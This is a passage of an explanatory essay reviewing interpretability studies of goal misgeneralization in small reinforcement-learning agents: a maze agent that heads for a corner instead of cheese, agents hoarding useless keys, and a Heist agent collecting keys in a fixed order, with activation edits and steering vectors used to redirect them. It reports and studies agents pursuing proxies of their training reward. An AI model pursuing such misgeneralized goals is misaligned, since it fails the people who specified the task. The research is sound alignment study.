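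A commenter on the blog post had warned about this problem, known as multicollinearity. When two measurements rise and fall together, a regression can't easily divide the credit between them, and even the sign of a weight may mislead. The variance inflation factor measures how bad the problem is. For two measurements with correlation $r$ it is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.886^2} \approx 4.7$$

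The variance of each weight is therefore 4.7 times what it would be if the distances were unrelated. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio above 4 is a warning sign.

The commenter asked about a fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. The blog post's regression had included this distance and given it a puzzling positive weight. That regression scored 83.3%, against a baseline of 69.1%. Turner and colleagues replied that the weight looked like an artefact but that the results for the other three distances were robust. When they refitted the regression on many random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the measurements, the weights of the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never changed sign.

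That reply is only partly convincing. New splits of the same 5,239 mazes show that the fit is stable, but not that it would hold on new mazes. The group ran a second batch of 10,000 mazes, where straight-line distance was not predictive in some regressions, and wrote that they weren't sure why. The paper also mentions a second set of mazes, but reports only that the conclusions held.

Results for the other networks are also mixed. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three distances for every network from $n=3$ to $n=15$, on about 550 mazes each. Path distance to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative weights in all 13 networks. The weight on straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

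The evidence for path distance is stronger because the researchers could change it directly. They compared mazes with a short and a long walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, and the agent was far less likely to head for the cheese when the walk was long. They measured the agent's choice at the decision square, which avoids a flaw in the regression. The regression counts only whether the agent reached the cheese, and a long walk gives an agent that moves partly at random more chances to go astray.

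The strongest predictor is the distance between the cheese and the corner. This surprised one reader of the blog post, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. But the network's last layers weight each location separately, so it can learn to respond more to cheese in some regions than in others. Another commenter plotted the agent's success against the cheese's position in 10,000 mazes. Success was perfect in the region used for training. Outside that region, it clearly depended on the distance between the cheese and the corner, but not linearly, so the regression is only a rough summary of the relationship.

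### Several goals, or one weighted response

Mini and colleagues infer that the policy pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". They reason that because the agent can reach both the cheese and the corner, and features of the maze predict which one it goes for, something in the situation must select the goal. This is a good argument against random choice between two goals, but not against the feature account, because they assume from the start that the agent has goals to choose between.

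A sceptic can point out that the equation contains three weighted distances and no term for a goal. The agent is more likely to choose the cheese when it is nearby, and more likely still when the cheese is near the corner, where all the cheese it was ever rewarded for had been. Two goals of fixed value would not produce this pattern, because moving the cheese away from the corner changes neither its value nor how far the agent has to walk to it. One could say instead that the agent wants cheese more when it is near the corner, but the prediction still comes from the distances, and "wants" adds nothing to it at the decision square.

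However, the three distances predict only whether the agent will reach the cheese, not which way it will turn. To predict its next twenty moves, an observer must also assume that it will take the only route there. The regression's outcome, "reached the cheese", comes from the goal account. A full feature account would need to explain how the agent finds the route, which a weighted sum of three distances doesn't do.

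The case for a second goal, the corner, is weaker. The data record only whether the agent got the cheese, so a run in which it stalled short of the corner counts the same in this regression as one in which it arrived there. And if the agent were weighing two destinations, a more distant corner should make the cheese more attractive, but the distance from the decision square to the corner did not, on its own, predict whether the agent got the cheese.

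In the blog post's regression, the agent chose cheese more often when the corner region was further away. One commenter pointed out that this is to be expected if distance puts the agent off the corner as it does the cheese. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a decision square far from the corner looks less like the training mazes. They came to regard the positive weight on distance to the corner as an artefact, partly because it changed sign when they added other variables to the regression. But a change of sign doesn't prove that, since controlling for one variable can reveal an effect that it had masked. Turner and colleagues, who argue that the agent has several goals, may therefore have dismissed some of the better evidence that reaching the corner is one of them.

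### Would the agent go out of its way?

Turner's group proposed a test for whether an agent has come to value a proxy. The experimenter puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation with several things that were correlated with reward in training, arranged so that pursuing one means a detour from another. The experimenter then changes how hard they are to reach, for example by moving one much closer. If the agent makes a detour for each of them, it must value all of them to some extent, but if it never makes a detour for one, it doesn't value that one.

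The decision squares come fairly close to this design. There, the agent must leave the path to the corner to reach the cheese, and it did so in most mazes. It went for the cheese less often when the walk was longer, so the cheese seems to pass this test.

The length of the detour doesn't by itself explain whether the agent goes for the cheese, though. Turner and colleagues describe a maze in which it goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the top-right corner, and another in which it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from that corner. If the agent simply liked cheese enough to go four extra squares, it would also go two. These are only two hand-picked mazes, but the behavior is consistent with the regression, in which the cheese's distance from the corner was by far the most useful predictor.

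The evidence that the agent values the corner is weaker. The regression data contain no comparable test that changed only how hard the corner was to reach. The agent does sometimes pass up cheese on its way there, and in one maze it heads for the top right from a square only three squares from the cheese. But the agent gave something up only if it valued the cheese at that spot, which is in doubt.

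Calling these choices detours is also questionable. A detour still leads to the original destination, but the episode ends when the agent reaches the cheese, so we can't observe whether it would have continued to the corner.

Even if the agent reliably left its path to get cheese, that would not rule out the feature account, because a learned pull towards nearby cheese would have the same effect. It would be stronger evidence of a goal if the agent accepted the same number of extra steps for cheese wherever it lay, since a fixed value for cheese would then predict its choices better than a list of positions and responses. But the number of extra steps this agent accepts depends on where the cheese is. The mazes also can't show whether the agent would look for another route if someone blocked its way to the cheese, because they have no loops and so offer only one route.

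## What happened when researchers changed activations inside the maze agent?

Behaviour alone can't distinguish a cheese goal from a learned pull towards cheese, so it helps to look inside the network. Mini and colleagues changed activations in the $n=5$ network while it ran, without retraining it. If part of the network holds a target's location, changing that part should send the agent somewhere else, by a route that works in the current maze.

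The researchers worked at a layer about halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations for every picture. The grids are coarser than the 25×25 squares of the game, but they keep its layout, so an activation in the top left of a channel mostly reflects the top left of the picture. Mini and colleagues note in their blog post that a pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and one in the middle about 100. In a large maze, therefore, no single activation in this layer can reflect the whole route to the cheese.

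### Channels that track the cheese

Peli Grietzer, one of the group, found the first useful channel, channel 55, by looking through the grids. Its values were positive where the cheese was and negative nearly everywhere else, and the positive values moved with the cheese. When he set the whole channel to zero, the agent became slightly less drawn to the cheese in dozens of mazes, and he saw no other effect. The group checked all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven that tracked the cheese.

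A channel can have high values at the cheese and still carry information about walls or corridors. To check whether the eleven channels did, Mini and colleagues used activation resampling. They ran the network on maze A but replaced the values of the eleven channels with those the network computes on another maze, B, leaving the remaining 117 channels unchanged. If the eleven channels affect behaviour only through the position of the cheese, the swap should change behaviour when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes, but not when it is in the same place.

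They tried this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in maze B was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. That gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of 200. Even a perfect intervention would change the action in well under 100% of cases, because the new cheese position will sometimes call for the same exit from the decision square, and sometimes the agent was going to the corner anyway.

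The figure counts all changes, though, whether or not they are moves towards the new position. The evidence on whether the agent moved towards that position comes from a set of example mazes. When the borrowed activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where that cheese would have been. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it usually went to the top right instead, much as it often does when real cheese is far from the corner.

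A second measure showed a weaker effect. For 30 mazes, the group calculated the action probabilities at every free square before and after the swap, then averaged the differences.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters for the eleven channels and not for the others. But about 70% of the disturbance from swapping the eleven channels occurs even when the cheese hasn't moved, and that part should be close to zero if the channels carried only its position. Mini and colleagues concede that the numbers are weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the output, and they point out that an average over all squares hides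 large changes at a few important ones. Both points are reasonable, since most corridors allow only one sensible move wherever the cheese is. Still, the data support only the claim that the eleven channels mainly carry the position of the cheese.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

The group then set an activation by hand instead of copying one. They changed one number in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen maze square, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The channel's normal value at the cheese is only about 0.6, so the edit was roughly nine times larger, and the group had tuned the edit's size on one maze.

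This is the project's most striking result because the edit specifies a position but not how to get there. The edited value stays the same as the agent moves, yet the agent goes up in one corridor and left in the next, as the walls require. A signal that only made "up" more likely couldn't do this. Something later in the network must combine the marked position with the maze layout and the agent's location, even when there is no cheese at that position.

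To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the mazes and targeted every square in turn. They scored each attempt by the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path to the target:

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting square, $s_t$ is the target $t$ steps away, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct next step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. The root turns the product into an average per step, so long paths don't score badly just because they are long.

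In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the group edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. The score reflects the agent's probability of taking each step along a path, so it is not a success rate. An agent that picked at random among its five actions would score 0.2 on every path. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would have less than a one in a thousand chance of walking a 20-step path without a wasted move, though it could waste some moves and still arrive.

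Squares on the way to the top-right corner also score well without any edit, because the agent tends to go that way. The group allowed for this by dividing each edited score by the unedited one. The ratio was above 1 at every distance from the path to the corner, so the edits helped everywhere on average. But the edited scores fell steeply with distance, from about 0.9 for squares on the path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it, which is not much better than random. In the comments under the blog post, Turner guessed, without running the numbers, that editing eleven activations in the largest mazes would bring the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

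The effect of maze size shows how far impressions from a few mazes can mislead. Turner, in a follow-up post, wrote that the agent tends to be harder to redirect in small mazes. The later measurements over 100 mazes went the other way, with average scores falling as mazes got larger. (Large mazes have more squares that are a long way off the path to the corner, which may be most of the reason.)

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they didn't find. They may well be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because real cheese produces a natural pattern across many neighbouring activations, while the edit puts one oversized number in an otherwise unchanged grid. That difference could make the edit less effective even if the network tracked cheese only through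 the eleven channels.

Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The group's preliminary analysis suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

### Subtracting the cheese

The first intervention the group tried was a steering vector. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese in the picture and once without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations:

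$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$$

$A$ stands for all 32,768 activations at the chosen layer, $m$ for the maze, $c$ for the position of the cheese, $\varnothing$ for no cheese and $s_0$ for the starting square. During a later run, with the agent at any square $s$, they added a multiple $\alpha$ of this vector:

$$A'(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

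At the starting square, subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so an effect there would be trivial. At other squares, the agent's position has changed the activations and the subtraction is no longer exact. The researchers still used the same vector at every square. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly headed for the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size didn't redirect the agent this way but left it unable to navigate.

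Adding the vector with $\alpha = +1$ changed almost nothing. This contradicted the group's first hypothesis, that the vector measured how much the agent wanted cheese, because adding it should then have made the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. A ceiling doesn't explain the result. Although the median probability was already high, the agent passes up the cheese in some mazes, and those left plenty of room for improvement.

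Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location in the image, while adding it only repeats information the network already has about the cheese. Unlike a general change in how strongly the agent seeks cheese, this explanation predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in the same place. The group's tests supported this prediction. The vector from one maze had no effect in a small maze with the cheese elsewhere, but it worked in a maze with very different walls and the cheese in the same position. It usually still worked when the cheese was up to two squares away.

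They also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the picture. In two of the mazes they show, the agent behaved the same way in both cases, but in another it didn't. Removing the cheese is therefore a good but imperfect approximation of what the subtraction does.

Turner predicted, with 80% confidence, that the method would also clearly work on at least seven of the other 14 maze networks. It worked on nearly all of them. The result was ambiguous for $n=2$, which rarely goes to the cheese, and $n=1$ ignores cheese, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove.

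The cheese vector therefore resembles the edits that blinded Hilton's CoinRun network to buzzsaws. Both remove an object from what later layers can respond to. A commenter on the maze group's blog post reasoned that subtracting cheese from the pixels would also make the agent ignore it, and that the method should keep working at later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. The layer where it stopped working would then suggest where the network begins to select moves. Testing the method layer by layer would have been more informative about goals than the vector itself.

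### Adding the corner

Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner used this to make a second vector. He took a maze, $m$, and an altered copy, $m^{+}$, with a corridor opened so that the highest reachable square on the right was further up, and again subtracted one set of activations from the other:

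$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m^{+}, c, s_0) - A(m, c, s_0)$$

(The formula in the main text of the paper has the two mazes the other way round and leaves out the cheese in one of them. The version here follows the paper's appendix and Turner's post.)

Turner had already failed to find other vectors, and gave this attempt a 30% chance of working. With the vector added, the agent went to the top-right corner more often, including in mazes where it normally stops short of that corner. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one. Adding five or ten times the vector changed little beyond that, and at twenty times the agent started going down and left.

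This time, subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, and that adding the vector raises it. But if so, subtracting the vector should lower that priority.

Grietzer's idea about hiding the cheese can be extended to cover both vectors. Suppose both change what the network detects in the picture, and neither changes what the agent pursues. The ordinary maze already contains cheese but not the extra corridor, so removing the cheese or adding the corridor would have an effect, while adding cheese or removing the corridor would not. Nobody has tested this, but one of Turner's odder results supports it. When he took the corner vector from a 3×3 maze and added it in a large one, the agent went competently to the middle of the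 large maze. The game pads small mazes with walls on all sides to fill the picture, so the agent had gone to where the small maze's top-right corner had been, close to the middle of the picture.

A vector from one maze sent the agent to the corner in a second maze as intended, but in a third the agent did something more like going up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. So the vector may work at least partly by pushing the agent in a particular direction.

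Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and the two effects were roughly additive. This surprised the group, who had expected two large changes to the same 32,768 numbers to interfere. In the paper's heading, they claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere, and their evidence is a handful of illustrated mazes. One would expect additive effects if the network adds up separate influences on each move, but also if the edits altered two different places in the picture, because the two changes would then hardly overlap.

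### Channels for "up" and "right"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a student project from July 2023, studied the last convolutional layer of the same network. That layer feeds two fully connected layers that choose the action, so it should hold the network's information about the maze in a form close to a decision.

The student built two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. The student then looked for the channels whose activations differed most between them. The total activation of channel 121 was 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. In rotated versions of the mazes, the total was again high only when the way to the cheese was up. Channel 73 did the same for "right", and others among the ten most affected channels seemed to correspond to "left", "down" or two directions at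 once. The student didn't check those others on random mazes.

The researchers then collected decision squares in 25×25 mazes where a channel's total was above 30, with a thousand squares for each condition on channel 121. The table shows where the indicated direction led and how often the agent's most likely move was in that direction.

| Channel and cheese position | Led to the cheese | Led to the corner | Agent went that way |
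|---|---|---|---|
| 121 ("up"), cheese in top-right 5×5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| 121 ("up"), cheese elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |
| 73 ("right"), cheese in top-right 5×5 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 73 ("right"), cheese elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

When the cheese is in its training region, a high value in channel 121 means that the cheese is up. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high value more often means that the corner is up, and the agent still goes up. The student notes that this contrast is probably exaggerated, because decision squares in the training condition are closer to both the cheese and the corner. The pattern is still a nearly ideal example of the feature account, because the later layers keep acting on the signal when it no longer indicates the direction of the cheese.

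However, the same table shows that channel 121 isn't a directional bias like the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right. A decision square also has an exit that leads back the way the agent came, but when channel 121 was above 30, "up" always led to the cheese or the corner. This is modest evidence, because the agent starts at the bottom left and the way back is seldom up. It does suggest that earlier layers had already processed information about the route before the channel became active.

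To find out whether the channel affects behaviour, the student set it to zero and compared the edited agent with the original in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares. The cheese was always in the bottom-right corner, where a push upwards is usually unhelpful. (In 25×25 mazes the original agent almost never finds cheese in that corner.) The original agent found the cheese in 40% of mazes and the edited one in 52%. Only the edited agent succeeded in 15.7% of mazes and only the original in 3.5%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The published percentages for the four combinations of success and failure add up to only 98, presumably because of a slip, but the error is too small to reverse the result.

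The improvement shows that channel 121 causes the agent to do worse in these mazes. The student concludes that high values make the agent go up. That is very likely right, but the experiment counted how often the agent found cheese, not which moves it made. Another test would be to put the cheese in the top-left corner, where zeroing the channel should make the agent worse. If zeroing made the agent better there too, that would suggest the channel pulls the agent towards the old corner more than it pushes it upwards.

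Zeroing the channel made the agent less inclined to go up, and because the agent starts at the bottom left, it then finds whatever is at the bottom of the maze more often. The edit would presumably have made it reach an empty bottom-right corner more often too, so it would also be wrong to say that the edit made the agent want cheese more.

No single channel determines the agent's decision. When the student zeroed 16 important channels at once, the agent's behaviour changed substantially, but in the maze shown it would still have gone to the cheese. The student considered this a poor test because some channels are never near zero in normal operation. For example, channel 7 in this layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so zero is as unnatural for it as +5.5 is for channel 55 in the middle layer.

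From these results, the student proposed that many components respond to different aspects of the picture, each pushing for a particular action, and that the last layers add up these pushes. The agent would go to the cheese if the total for the exit leading there was larger. The student's "wild guess" was that some components push towards the corner because the network first learned to go there, then began learning to go to the cheese, and training ended before the earlier habit had gone.

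### Does channel 55 encode where the cheese is, or a wish for it?

Mini and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why they described it that way. The channel could simply encode where the cheese is, in which case falsifying that information would send an agent that wants cheese to the wrong place without changing its motives.

The objection matters because the paper's abstract calls the edited channels "goal representations". If the commenter is right, those channels represent an object that the agent approaches, and the goal, if there is one, is somewhere else.

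One of the group's two replies was empirical. Several channels encode the position of the cheese, but they seem to feed different computations, each of which draws the agent to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, works only in some parts of the maze. On this view, each channel activates one particular way of pursuing cheese rather than just recording where the cheese is. This is a good point if it holds up, but the evidence was preliminary, and the group wrote in its blog post that it didn't yet deeply understand how later layers use any of these channels.

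In the other reply, Turner said that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he means the part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a region of the maze, which follows the cheese when there is any. Channel 55 is in that part, so changing the channel changes the motivation. He added that any motivation must be made up of steps that are not themselves motivations, and that people find this strange when they first see it.

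Turner's definition counts everything between detecting the cheese and moving towards it as motivation, which makes the commenter's distinction impossible to draw, though he is surely right that nobody should expect to find a desire stored in a channel. The commenter replied that in a cleverer agent with complicated plans, changing a value might reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, whereas changing a belief wouldn't. Turner agreed about beliefs and said that this sort of control wasn't his main interest.

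An edit that changed how strongly the maze agent pursues cheese, without changing where it registers the cheese, would suggest that the network has separate beliefs and desires. Researchers tried adding the cheese vector, which didn't make the agent pursue cheese more strongly, and subtracting the corner vector, which didn't make it pursue the corner less. This counts against describing the network as having separate beliefs and desires. The result isn't surprising, because cheese was the only source of reward in training, so the network never had to register cheese without also approaching it. Agents that must collect several objects in turn would be a better test, because the same object is sometimes worth approaching and sometimes not.

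### A movable target or a sum of pushes

The single-activation edit is the strongest evidence for a movable target. An observer who knows which square the edit marks can predict a sequence of different moves in many mazes, at least for squares not far from the path to the corner. The feature account can describe this result afterwards as combined responses to the marked position and to walls, but nobody has yet worked out how such responses produce a route in this network. The resampling examples also support a movable target, as does the small-maze vector that sent the agent to the middle of a large maze.

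The edits mostly changed where the agent went and didn't confuse it, which is further evidence that it had a target. If the network had used the cheese channels to work out where the corner was, for instance, false cheese positions should have damaged its navigation generally.

Several results suggest that the maze agent chooses its moves by adding up separate influences. Channels 121 and 73 are associated with particular moves, and zeroing channel 121 changed the agent's success without disabling it. The cheese vector and the corner vector have roughly additive effects. When researchers edited activations to set a new target, the agent often went toward the corner instead, which it wouldn't do if the network chose one destination and then found a route to it.

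However, the "up" and "right" channels are weaker evidence than they look. Any network that chooses moves must represent moves at some stage, and one would expect it to do so in the last layer before the output. A network that planned a complete route to the cheese would also end with something like channel 121. The sum of pushes is also compatible with more than the feature account. A commenter on the student project pointed out that it is basically the picture in shard theory, the hypothesis behind Turner's work, in which several motivational circuits are active in different situations and their outputs add up to a decision. The student agreed. The two accounts describe the same structure and differ in whether its components are called motivations or learned responses.

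The edit should work about equally well anywhere if the network has a general method for reaching a marked square, but it should fail far from the path to the corner if the network has a collection of responses learned with cheese in the top right. It largely does fail there. The pull towards the corner could explain these failures equally well, because it persists during the edit and the agent has to turn away from it to reach a target far off that path. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by weakening the pull and then marking a distant square, but the obvious way to weaken it, subtracting the corner vector, had no effect.

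## What do agents that must collect several objects track?

Games with several objects require more of an agent than the cheese mazes did, because a chest is worth visiting only if the agent holds a key, and a gem behind a lock is worth approaching only once the lock is open.

Langosco and colleagues built a keys-and-chests game based on an idea that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it walks over. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, but not for collecting keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

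In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys could never open anything. The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the picture, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests in the maze remained unopened.

Langosco and colleagues describe both habits in words ("routinely", "occasionally") and don't count how often each occurs. They do show that the agent earned much less reward in the test levels than in training. The comparison is loose because the number of keys limits the reward in training, the number of chests limits it in the test, and the two numbers may differ.

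### How a worthless key comes to matter

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". This was close to perfect play in training because chests outnumbered keys, so every key could open a chest. They add that the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which gives the learning process more events to work with.

The training algorithm shows how an unrewarded event can count as progress. PPO credits an action partly by how much better the situation became right after it:

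$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(o_{t+1}) - \hat V(o_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the agent picks up a key, $r_t$ is zero, but once the critic has learned that keys lead to opened chests, its estimate jumps. This makes $\delta_t$ positive, so the moves that led to the key become more likely. Later values of $\delta$ count too, but each step of delay multiplies their weight by 0.999 × 0.95, which leaves only about 7% after 50 steps. So most of the credit for walking to a key probably came from picking it up, much as if the key itself had carried a reward. Nobody has measured this in the keys-and-chests agent, but it follows from the settings that Langosco and colleagues report.

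This explanation is consistent with both accounts. On the goal account, training gave the agent a goal of having keys, first as a means and then for its own sake, which is why Langosco and colleagues classify the case under "instrumental goals". On the feature account, training made the agent more likely to move towards pictures of keys.

The second half of their description is hard for the goal account to explain. If the agent's goal were to hold as many keys as possible, it should avoid chests, because opening one uses up a key. If the goal were to pick up keys, chests would be irrelevant and the agent would visit them only by accident. A reader of the group's first write-up suggested that the agent might be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. That fits the typical test run better, but it only describes the order in which the agent works and doesn't explain why it follows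 that order.

### Chasing keys it already has

The inventory error is the best evidence that the agents pursue pictures of keys. An agent that sought to own keys would gain nothing by going to the corner, because it already owned the keys shown there.

A convolutional network could plausibly make this mistake because its filters respond to a key in the display just as they do to a key in the maze. The network can't learn to ignore the corner, because the agent has no memory and the display is its only evidence that it holds a key and that a chest will open. It therefore has to treat a key in the maze as something to move toward, and the same image in the corner as a sign that a chest will open. In training, keys were scarce and the agent could soon use them, so the display probably never held many. In the test levels, keys accumulated in the display until they were the only ones left on screen.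 This explanation is a guess, but it could be checked by plotting how often the error occurs against the number of keys on display.

A defender of the goal account can reply that the agent wants keys and is mistaken about where they are, just as a person who tries to pick up a coin painted on the pavement wants coins but is mistaken about what is there. This is a fair reply, so the error alone can't show which account is right. However, the goal account has to assume both a goal and a false belief, whereas the feature account assumes only a response to a feature.

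Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. That would show whether the agent behaves more like a key collector than a chest opener, but not whether it is collecting keys or responding to pictures of keys. In an ordinary maze, a good navigator that heads for the nearest picture of a key will look just like a key collector. The comparison therefore needs a third program that heads for the nearest picture of a key, and levels where the three programs behave differently.

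| Change to the level | Opens chests, with keys as a means | Collects keys | Approaches pictures of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent already holds a key for every chest | Goes to the chests | Goes on collecting | Goes on collecting |
| Walls enclose the nearest key, and another key is reachable | Goes to the reachable key, if it needs one | Goes to the reachable key | Gets stuck near the enclosed key |
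| The game draws held keys in a different corner | Ignores them | Ignores them | Sometimes heads for the new corner |

The surplus keys test the first row, and the result counts against the first column only. The enclosed key would be a more informative test, especially if the agent turned away from this nearby key and took a longer route to one it could reach. That behavior would be hard to describe as a response to pictures alone. An agent that got stuck beside the enclosed key might just lack practice with unreachable keys.

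### A fixed order of collection

The original Heist game adds a compulsory order. The player scores only by stealing a gem behind three colour-coded locks. *EnvGen* (2024) explains that each lock opens only after the previous one, so the player must open the blue lock before the green.

A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained an agent on Heist with PPO and summarised the results in a forum post. The network had five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze agent's, and the student trained it for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent mastered the game, earning an average reward of 9.99. Some levels contained only the gem. The others had up to three keys, which the agent always had to take in the order blue, green, red.

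The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and placed the three keys and the gem at random in its four arms. The agent could walk straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

As with the surplus keys, the agent fetched something that was no longer useful, and this was clear from the picture, which contained no locks. The mistake was less harmful, though, because the agent loses only time if it goes on to the gem at the end of the sequence. The definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward, so this case may not meet it.

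### Adding the same number everywhere

The student tried to change the agent's choice by adding the same constant to every activation in a layer, and this worked surprisingly well. The edit is much cruder than the maze interventions, which changed activations at a chosen place or by a different amount at each place.

| Layer edited | Constant added | Object collected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
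| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

Editing the first layer sent the agent to the gem in up to half of the runs, more than editing any later layer did. At extreme values the agent more often collected nothing, but it could mostly still navigate. Steering vectors like those in the maze work were far less effective on this network. The student admits the method is somewhat unprincipled, because it is hard to know in advance which constant will lead to which object.

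A uniform shift can't encode a location or a route, so the network must already have been using the overall level of its activations for something. To find out what, the student put the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze and recorded one run. At each step, the student computed the network's activations four times, once with each of the four objects at the end of the same arm. The same channels were active for all four objects, and their average activations rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers. But within a channel, some objects gave consistently higher activations than others.

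The level of activation might encode which object the agent is pursuing, as the student concludes, or the apparent stage of the game, because the experiment varied the two together. A maze that contains only a gem looks like the last stage of an ordinary Heist level, after the agent has used all its keys, and a maze that contains only a red key looks like the stage before.

### Marking the places still to visit

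The student's explanation is based on tracking activations through whole episodes. In many channels, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected an object. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, it rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8. Values were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and they rose to nearly zero around an object's location after the agent collected it. On this reading, strongly negative values in the later layers mark regions still to visit, and values near zero mark finished ones.

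To test this, the student set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze. The maze didn't change, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in every test. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever object stood there. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect every time, and leaving out just one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

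Unlike the cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found in the maze agent, the same channels in the Heist network tracked all four objects, and they naturally marked them with negative values. Each channel might have been a mixture of several simpler signals. To check, the student trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features, but these didn't produce separate features for the objects either.

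The student suggests that networks represent goals differently when a task has several goals rather than one. That may be true, but the two networks also differ in depth and training, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

The zeroing result also has a simpler explanation. Setting a region to zero removes everything the layer had registered there, including the object. If the later layers receive no information about three of the four objects, an agent that approaches objects will go to the fourth. It would avoid the zeroed arms whichever objects were in them, so the shuffling test doesn't separate the two explanations. The student's best argument for marks is that zero is an ordinary value in this layer, and the value a region takes once the agent has finished with it. Hiding an object and marking its region as finished may therefore be the same operation in this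 network.

A sharper test would write strongly negative values into an empty corridor. If such values mean "still to visit", the agent should go there. In a related experiment, the student set one channel to a chosen value at one location, which could pull the agent towards it. But most of the successful edits used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, the opposite direction from the marks the student had observed. The student treats these edits as a way to probe the network's weights, not to imitate how it normally works.

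The idea of marks could explain why adding a constant sends the agent to the green key. Early in a level many regions are strongly negative, and the constant raises them all, so the layer looks as it would later in the game, when green is next. If so, larger constants should send the agent to red and finally to the gem. Something like this happens in the second layer, where red peaks at +0.30 and there is a small rise in gems at +0.40. It doesn't happen in the last layer, where red needed a negative constant and no constant sent the agent to the gem in more than about 3% of runs. The student has no firm explanation for the negative case but suggests that the signal might wrap around.

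The student also acknowledges that the study covers only one game and one small network, and that most results come from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one moment in training. The marks appeared at other checkpoints too, but the roles of particular channels changed. The constants push activations outside their normal range, so they may redirect the agent through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

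### Goal, habit or stage detector

The reward in Heist is for the gem, but the hypothesis that the agent is trying to get the gem predicts the wrong first move in the cross maze. On a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, as summarized in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that it is "well-predicted" by the hypothesis that it optimizes some utility function. By that measure, the gem is a poor candidate for the agent's goal here. A utility function that gives points for blue, green, red and gem in that order predicts the agent's behaviour much better, but it does little more than restate the order in which training made the agent collect things.

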